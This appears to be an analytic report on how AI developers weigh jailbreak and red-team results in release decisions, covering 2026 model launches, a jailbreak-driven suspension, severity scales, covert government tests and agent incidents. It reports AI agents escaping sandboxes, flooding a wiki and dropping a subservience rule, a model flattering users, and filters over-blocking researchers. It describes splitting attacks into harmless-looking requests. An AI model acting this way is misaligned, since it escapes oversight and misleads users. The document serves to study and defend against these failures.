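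The fallback rate, which is the share of sessions the filters interrupt, says little about the attack success rate. Suppose 1,000 of a million sessions are attacks, and the filters interrupt 50,000 sessions, or 5 percent. If they catch every attack, the other 49,000 interrupted sessions belong to people with no bad intentions. If they catch only half the attacks and interrupt the same number of other sessions, the fallback rate falls only to 4.95 percent, while the attack success rate rises from zero to 50 percent.

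Fable 5 would have narrowly failed a release gate of 5 percent attack success on the automated test. Anthropic did not treat the remaining successful attacks as a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server and could have legitimate uses. It had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex, realistic tasks against the finished system. Attacks on the same test succeeded more than ten times as often against Opus 4.8, which was already on general release but was far less dangerous. In a test of turning known Firefox flaws into attacks, Opus 4.8 produced a complete attack in 8.8 percent of trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4 percent. An attack success rate that is tolerable for Opus 4.8 could therefore be much too high for a more dangerous model.

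Users complained more about the filters than about jailbreaks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, answered that the practical alternative to falling back to Opus in 5 percent of cases was using Opus all the time, since Anthropic would not have released Mythos to everyone. This is a good argument for most customers, but it is less reassuring for biologists. Anthropic routed most biology and chemistry requests to the older model, so biologists were interrupted much more often than the average over all sessions suggests.

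#### Safeguards without a crossed threshold

Anthropic did not rely only on its own risk thresholds to decide which safeguards Fable 5 needed. The company divides hacking ability into two tiers and placed Mythos 5 in the lower one, where a model still depends on people to complete large operations. It added the new cyber safeguards anyway because the model had performed so well in tests.

Anthropic made a similar choice in biology. Its higher threshold, CB-2, concerns models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. In one exercise, biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, used Mythos 5 to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist did better than all three pairs with a specialist in plant disease. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working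 days without AI tools, compared with 16 hours in the exercise. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models", so it restricted access to advanced biology.

With those restrictions in place, Anthropic described the risk from new chemical and biological weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty". It added that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model. Anthropic released the model after publishing this assessment, and so clearly accepted the risk in writing.

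Tests of ordinary conversations also led to changes. In longer exchanges about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 without standing instructions responded appropriately in 58 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent for Mythos Preview. Both figures are uncertain by about 14 points. Reviewers found that Fable 5 more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, a practice that clinicians dispute. Before the launch, Anthropic rewrote the instructions for its own chat service, where the rate was then 96 percent. Anthropic wrote that the new instructions were less effective at stopping the model from validating self-harm as a way of coping. Companies that build their own products on Fable 5 don't get these instructions automatically, so the 58 percent figure is more relevant to a company planning a chatbot for vulnerable people.

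According to Quartz, Anthropic said that the American government, the British institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing without finding a universal jailbreak. Within days of the launch, however, a jailbreak prompted US export controls, and Anthropic had to suspend access. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the models returned on July 1 with an additional classifier.

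### A wider margin for Fable 5.1

Anthropic released the next version on September 1, again in two forms. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was available to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. The model was better at hacking, so Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin", under which the filters would still block some harmless and borderline requests.

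Fable 5.1's filters interrupted fewer legitimate users than Fable 5's had at launch. Anthropic now let everyone search source code for security flaws, which mostly helps the people who maintain the code. It still blocked the same search in compiled programs, where the original code is missing, because attackers need that more often. Anthropic's automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, so the change caused no obvious loss of resistance.

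After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared way to rate jailbreaks. The system card for Fable 5.1 describes four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

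Reporting no critical jailbreaks is a weaker claim than reporting no universal ones. In Anthropic's example, a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to use, and it works on a model that adds a lot to an attacker's abilities. A universal jailbreak that took an expert two weeks to find might not qualify. Anthropic also wrote that nobody had found a critical jailbreak for the original Fable 5, even though a jailbreak had led to that model's suspension. A severity scale is more informative than a count of successes, but a company that uses one to decide on releases should state in advance which level would stop a release.

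#### When is a split-up task a jailbreak?

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1, sent over 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic's review of these shows how much a result can depend on the rules for counting breaks.

In one of the eleven cases, Fable 5.1 found and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers divided an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without telling the model the target or the purpose. Six of these produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers got one with the help of a weaker model, which either assembled the attack from Fable 5.1's answers or wrote the part that aimed it at the target. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 alone did not produce a complete attack in any task.

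That is correct by Anthropic's definition, and the testers had to do a lot of manual work. But a criminal can also use two models. Anthropic expects that weaker models would achieve comparable results without Fable 5.1. Giving the same testers the same hours with only the weaker model would check this. If they still produced the four attacks, Fable 5.1 would have added little, and if they failed, the attacks would have depended on its harmless-looking answers.

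Other testers had less success. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 100 borderline questions and none of 100 harmful ones. In 24 scenarios with flawed code, the attacker got the model to identify flaws and, in some scenarios, to write inputs that demonstrated them, but not to produce a working attack. Under a policy that banned all searches for flaws, the same answers might have counted as failures of the safeguards.

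#### Warning signs that did not stop the release

Some results for Fable 5.1 were worse than for its predecessor, Fable 5. On harmful requests in seven languages, with no jailbreak attempts, standing instructions or additional safeguards, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.7 percent of the time, compared with 96.9 percent for Fable 5. Its failure rate of 5.3 percent was slightly above a 5 percent limit. With the standing instructions Anthropic uses in its own chat service, the failure rate was 0.5 percent.

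Anthropic says that it grades these answers strictly, and that most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model refused to give a dose for an injection but then described how to make injecting safer, as some doctors would. The example supports Anthropic's decision to read the answers as well as measure the rate, though it does not show how many of the other failures were equally defensible.

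A different test came closer to crossing a threshold that Anthropic had set in advance. Its staff tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without refusals could run an influence campaign. The score fell within the range associated with the higher of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test no longer distinguished well between strong models and the targets were simulated rather than real people.

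Both criticisms of the test are fair, but Anthropic could have raised them before it knew the score. If a company discounts a test only when a model scores in the range that would affect the release decision, the test cannot block a release. Anthropic should replace the test or say what further evidence would settle the question.

Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes, from "very low" to "low". It cited incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The release went ahead with the higher estimate.

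### Fable 5.2 and the demand for a number

The two-form release had become routine by November 9. Anthropic again offered Fable to everyone and invited organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos through its recently expanded verification programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Access to Mythos, the less restricted form, thus depended increasingly on who the user was, which jailbreak tests do not measure. A bank that adopted this approach would also need to test whether an impostor could pass its checks.

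Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 was better at finding software flaws and less inclined to break out of isolated test environments. The second result is welcome after the summer's incidents, but it concerns what the model does on its own initiative, not whether a user can jailbreak Fable 5.2.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the new system card, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, and he agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but he asks what higher number would have changed the answer. In the latest biology exercise, graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, up from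 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Readers cannot tell whether an estimate of 30 or 100 days would have crossed the threshold.

Mowshowitz's main disagreement concerns a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up research. In June, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 was below this threshold, partly because the company had not seen AI double its rate of progress for a sustained period. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated shortly before the launch of 5.2 that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate is too close to 2, and its upper range too high, to show that the company is safely below a doubling. A numerical threshold still leaves room for judgement if nobody has decided whether the best estimate or the upper limit must stay below it.

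### A browser agent released in stages

Anthropic took a more gradual approach with an agent that operates the Chrome browser. In August 2025, it gave the agent to a small group of paying subscribers and put others on a waiting list. The company had tested the agent against prompt injection before the pilot, and it published the attack success rates with and without its safeguards. The safeguards lowered the success rate, but some attacks still worked.

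Limited access was therefore one of the safeguards. Anthropic also blocked the agent from some high-risk types of website and had it ask permission before actions such as purchases. Later in the year, as its models and safeguards improved, the company offered the agent to more subscribers. It tied this expansion to its growing confidence in the safeguards rather than to a stated attack success rate.

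A small pilot can make sense because expected harm, given earlier as N × s × H, is proportional to the number of attacks. If the success rate and the harm per success stay the same, a pilot that exposes the agent to a hundredth as many attacks causes a hundredth of the expected harm. The developer also learns what people ask the agent to do and which attacks appear on real websites, which it can't fully learn in a laboratory.

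A pilot with no incidents is limited evidence that an AI agent will be safe in a wider release. Criminals have little reason to design attacks for an agent that few people use, so attacks may increase faster than the number of users. If a bank gives its agent to 500 customers for a month and no data leaks, it has learned only that the agent works for those customers. The bank should keep running its own test attacks throughout the pilot, and decide before the pilot starts which results would let it add more customers and which would make it withdraw the agent.

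### Release records at other developers

The UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and OpenAI responded with repairs and still released both models. Finding weaknesses so that they can be repaired is the ordinary purpose of red teaming, but after such a repair a company needs a new test of the final system. Without one, the published result describes only the system before the repair, and nobody outside the company knows how well the final system resists attack.

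OpenAI would lose control of its open-weight model gpt-oss once it released it, so it had to decide beforehand whether to go ahead. In July 2025 it delayed the release for additional safety tests. Its researchers then simulated a well-funded, skilled attacker by training the model further to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the capability level OpenAI calls "High", and the company released gpt-oss in August.

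In this case, the decision depended on a category that OpenAI had defined in advance. But the category describes what a model can do, and experts have to judge whether the test results show that a model has reached it. An attack success rate would have been little use, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

Google's publications on Gemini 3 give no absolute attack success rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rate influenced the release. Meta's 2025 framework is clearer about consequences, since a high-risk rating should block a release, but it defines the ratings by the kind of harm a model could enable rather than by how often attacks on it succeed.

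xAI is the exception, because it had a numerical rule. But the model card for Grok 4.1, which it published while the 1-in-20 limit was in force, gave results for the input filter rather than the whole system, so readers could not check the release against the rule.

#### GPT-4o: when testers' doubts lost out

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. It praised bad ideas and could reinforce users' anger or delusions. No attacker was involved, but OpenAI had released the update despite a warning from human testers.

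OpenAI explained in May that the update had done well in its automated evaluations, and that users who tried it in a small comparison had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases specifically measured flattery, so it had no measurement of what concerned them. Its leaders gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

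The favourable numbers were also poor evidence about the fault the experts had noticed. People tend to like flattery, so a test of which answer users prefer may reward it. Including more users would have made the preference more certain, but not a better measure of whether the answers were good for them.

OpenAI said that it would add tests for flattery and treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative. Other companies could adopt a simple version of that rule, under which someone with authority must investigate any experienced tester's objection to a release and answer it in writing before the launch. A tester's vague impression may be wrong, but investigating it is usually easier than withdrawing a product that millions of people already use.

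### Preset lines and overall judgements

No developer described here publicly tied a release decision to whether an attack success rate crossed a threshold set in advance. xAI came closest with its written rule, but it did not publish the corresponding result. China's standard sets pass marks for answers and refusals, but these apply to the assessment of a service and show little about how its developer weighed jailbreaks. Elsewhere, success rates were one input among several. Anthropic considered them together with the hours experts had spent, the seriousness of the successful attacks, the model's abilities and the downside of blocking harmless requests.

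Companies publish system cards for models they release, so a model withheld because it failed a release threshold would usually be missing from the public record. Private limits may also have delayed some models that were later released. The public evidence can therefore show that companies released models despite unfavourable results, but not how often such results stopped a release.

Reviewers noticed early on that test results were only loosely connected to release decisions. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues (2024) compared red-teaming exercises across the industry and found that they differed in their purpose, what they attacked, and how the organisers used the findings. They warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". Companies have since published far more detail about their tests, but most of the policies that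 METR compared in 2025 had no numerical condition for adequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute was still criticising this gap in 2026.

Release decisions unavoidably involve some judgement. The tests of Fable 5 included attacks that succeeded only on trivial tasks, a jailbreak that took days to adapt and an investigation that was still under way, and no single percentage could have combined them sensibly. A fixed limit of 5 percent on the automated test would have blocked Fable 5 for exceeding it by 0.4 points on simple tasks, but would not have covered the Institute's unfinished investigation.

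A company can still commit to release rules before it sees the results. The bank's managers could write down that any theft of account data blocks the release, that a success rate above 0.5 percent on other serious goals requires a repair and a new test, and that a named executive decides on anything lower. They could allow exceptions if the executive explains each one in writing and the red team can add its objections. When the two thefts in 40 scenarios appeared in the report, the managers would have to repair the message tool or sign an exception.

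## What happened after release

The bank can count only the thefts that somebody detects, and a customer may never notice that a stranger has a list of her transactions. If the bank repaired the message tool, launched the agent and heard of no theft in the first year, that would not prove the tests were right. Suppose attackers made 2,000 attempts and 100 succeeded, a true success rate of 5 percent. A bank that detected a fifth of the thefts would know of only 20, or 1 percent of attempts. It might not know the number of attempts either, because a failed attack can look like an odd payment reference.

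AI developers have difficulty checking their tests against later events because real attackers differ from hired testers in their goals, skills and patience. Developers also keep changing their systems, so a weakness found after release may not have existed during testing. No developer described here has published a success rate for real attacks that can be compared with the rate from its tests. The evidence consists of individual cases, of which Claude Fable 5 is the best documented.

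### Fable 5 from launch to return

Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have jailbroken it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the hacker posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content past its safeguards.

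The two sides partly disagreed about what a jailbreak is. Anthropic accepted that the hacker had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, and called this a familiar weakness of nearly all language models. Anthropic did not count it as a jailbreak because the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse were still working. Under the broader definition used so far, refusal training is also a safeguard, so talking the model out of a refusal would be a jailbreak, though perhaps a minor one.

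Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so some of the screenshots may show Opus 4.8's answers. If testers of such a system don't record which model wrote each answer, they may report a working safeguard as a failure.

A different case led to the model's withdrawal. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that an export control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on June 12. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

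A US official confirmed the directive, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had presented its evidence only verbally. In August a group of senators wrote that the action raised "serious concerns about process, transparency, and strategic effect" (Senator Warner's office, 2026).

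Anthropic gave a fuller account on June 30. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave other models the same problems. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

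This is good evidence that the answers in the report were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because the researchers might have got more out of Fable 5 with a harder target. Anthropic also had an interest in the finding being minor.

The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days, with a new classifier that Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. Researchers at CAISI tried both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

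The 99 percent figure applies to one known technique and does not show how the classifier handles unreported ones. Anthropic does not say how many trials or variants it ran.

#### Did the tests predict it?

Pre-launch tests had predicted this kind of failure quite well. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute had obtained answers to single questions about software flaws within hours, and Anthropic had warned that narrow jailbreaks would turn up. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by June 30.

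The tests could not predict how the government would respond. Anthropic had decided that it could tolerate narrow jailbreaks if it detected and closed them quickly, but the Commerce Department evidently would not tolerate this one, at least until it knew more. Anthropic protested that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all releases of leading models. No attack success rate could have settled the dispute, because the two sides had never agreed how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify taking a model off the market.

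### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System is widely used to rate the severity of flaws in ordinary software. Anthropic is working with other companies on an equivalent for jailbreaks that help with hacking, and it published a draft after Fable 5 returned. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

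Assessors score a jailbreak on the same four criteria that Anthropic later used for Fable 5.1 and add up the scores to get a provisional level. They may raise this level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak has exposed a serious flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

The most important criterion is what the attacker gains. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they could not get from existing tools, including weaker AI models, scoring stops at CJS-0. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the technique it describes would probably score CJS-0 or close to it. The rule against lowering a level offers no protection at this step, because a developer that sees no gain for attackers never reaches the other three criteria. Someone other than the developer should therefore check every CJS-0 score.

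This scale grades techniques, whereas an attack success rate measures the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose 40 of 1,000 attempts succeed, 39 of them with a trick that produces nothing new and one with a method that would work against many targets. The success rate is 4 percent, almost all of it from the harmless trick. The severity scale excludes the trick as CJS-0 but might rate the other method as high. This makes the scale much better for deciding what to repair first, but a company still needs the success rate to know how often attackers succeed.

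Grading jailbreaks by severity is also useful when filters have a safety margin, meaning that they block some harmless requests to avoid missing harmful ones. An attacker who gets an answer to one of those harmless requests has bypassed a safeguard but gained almost nothing. A wider margin gives attackers more of these minor bypasses to find, so the number of reported jailbreaks could rise even as the system becomes safer.

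A jailbreak's severity level can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects it, so the same answer would score zero. Scoring this way is sensible for a single assessment, but it makes results from different years hard to compare. It could also gradually lower standards, because each new model with weak safeguards becomes part of the baseline for judging the next model's jailbreaks and makes them look harmless.

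The draft covers only hacking. Anthropic lists fraud and scams without malware as outside the scope of these classifiers, so a jailbreak that produced a message asking a customer for her password, the bank's third goal, might not get a grade. The bank would need its own scale, based on what its customers could lose.

### Loosening the filters

Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter on August 7. It had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users' harmless requests set off the original filter and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

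Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new filter reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Anthropic rewrote the list of permitted and forbidden content, consulted internal and external experts, retrained the classifier on new data and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests. Questions about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology now mostly pass the filter. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the older model, so professional researchers gained little.

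With Fable 5.1 in September, the cyber filters intervened about 60 percent less often per session for users of Anthropic's coding tool, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of the reduction came from the new rule on searching source code for flaws. Under that rule, much of what Amazon's researchers obtained in June would presumably no longer count as a bypass.

Anthropic announced the first two changes with a figure for only one kind of error:

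| Change in 2026 | Effect on attacks | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, new cyber classifier | Blocks one known technique in over 99% of cases | More false alarms in routine coding, no rate given |
| August 7, new biology classifier | Still "generally" triggers on harmful requests, no rate given | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1, new cyber filters for Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's automated attacker did about as well as before | About 60% fewer interventions per coding session |

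Readers need both figures to tell whether a filter has become more accurate or has only become stricter or more lenient.

Excessive caution can also do harm. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. The article also describes the opposite failure at OpenAI. Hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons after a model upgrade, and biology experts judged some of the answers "dangerously accurate".

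### Covert tests and real attacks

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested four chatbots in the spring of 2026 without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced workable plans for attacks, each in less than 12 hours. Two planned a car bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two planned an attack on the electrical grid.

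The safeguards reacted every time. The chatbots refused, text disappeared or the company suspended the account, but the investigators got around this with common techniques. A test that ended at the first refusal could therefore have passed all four systems. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

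All four tests succeeded, but the sample is small. If the tests were a random sample of such attempts, the true success rate for investigators with 12 hours would be at least 47 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The results are much weaker evidence about any single chatbot, because GAO tested each one only once and did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan. The tests took place in April, before Anthropic released Fable 5, and all four companies told GAO that they had since improved their safeguards. GAO's published results do not show whether the same techniques still work.

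It is also uncertain how much the chatbots added. According to GAO, the information was not new, but the chatbots combined it within hours instead of the weeks or months it would otherwise have taken. Giving a second team the same task and only a search engine would have tested that estimate. Bureau of AI's *How to Validate a Scary AI Red Team Result*, a checklist written in response to the first news reports, calls for such a baseline and for repeated runs. On a scale like Anthropic's, the size of this gain would determine whether the four plans counted as serious or informational.

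An earlier investigation by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN covered more systems than GAO's. In late 2025, they tested ten chatbots in 18 scenarios, using invented profiles that included minors, and most of the chatbots would help plan violent attacks (Cueto, *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*). The companies therefore had some public warning before GAO began its tests in April. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO study, plans hearings in January (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

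ABC News reports that authorities say gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. Anthropic disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. These cases show that people attempt serious misuse, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many similar attempts went unnoticed.

Developers look for unnoticed failures by searching real conversations. OpenAI uses AI models to read past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, and pick out those in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. The method can reveal faults that no tester thought of, and might have helped catch GPT-4o's flattery. It is less suited to finding jailbreaks, because a user who obtains forbidden instructions is likely to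 be pleased.

Anthropic relies more on people who report what they find. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a bounty programme for cyber jailbreaks and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It has also been keeping data for 30 days at a time to detect attacks, and now plans to let some business customers store that data themselves.

### Failures without an attacker

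Some of the most serious failures of 2026 involved no attack. From mid-May, AI agents at OpenAI posted on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by the agents and reconstructed deleted pages from the edit history. The researchers published their findings on September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the incident.

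OpenAI said it left the episode out because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That is a poor reason, because anyone estimating the risk needs to know when incidents repeat. Fortune (2026) notes that no American law required disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two days. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when.

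OpenAI then began publishing such cases regularly. On September 16, it disclosed six and announced a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). One of the six involved an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to Forlini (2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October, OpenAI disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of these critical, yet discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

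An attack success rate cannot include these cases, because it divides successful attacks by attempted attacks and these cases involve no attack. An agent could resist every planted instruction and still send a customer's statement to the wrong person because it was trying too hard to finish a task. The bank needs a separate rate for this, such as harmful actions per 10,000 ordinary tasks. If it ran 30,000 realistic tasks without a harmful action, it could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000. At a million tasks a year, that would still allow up to 100 incidents annually.

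Public lists of incidents cannot supply such a rate. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and grades them for overreach and deception. METR searched developers' public documents and found 21 cases from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. The difference probably reflects how much each company had published by then more than how its agents behaved. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

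### After a fix

The bank should save each successful attack it learns of as a regression test and repeat it on every later version. If the attack worked only some of the time, a single failure is weak evidence that the repair worked. An attack that succeeded on one try in ten must fail 29 times in a row before the bank can be 95 percent confident that the repair has lowered the rate. As in the bank's first retest, the test set should include variants of the attack and harmless requests. The engineers should not have seen the variants.

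The same tests are necessary after changes unrelated to security, such as a new model from the supplier or a looser filter. Failures that involved no attacker also belong in the test set, as ordinary tasks that the agent must finish without exceeding its authority.

The time it takes to fix a vulnerability matters as much as the attack success rate. The bank could accept about 100 thefts a year, given its annual limit of $50,000 and an average harm of $500 per theft. It expected 20,000 attacks a year, or about 55 a day. If someone published a method that worked 60 percent of the time, attackers would reach the year's limit in three days, and a repair that took a month would allow about 1,000 thefts.

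A developer should publish four dates for each serious failure: when it began, when somebody noticed it, when the fix took effect and when a new test confirmed the fix. The vulnerable version of Fable 5 was publicly available for three days, and the new classifier arrived 19 days after the directive. For the wiki, almost four months passed between the first known posts and the public report, which outsiders wrote.
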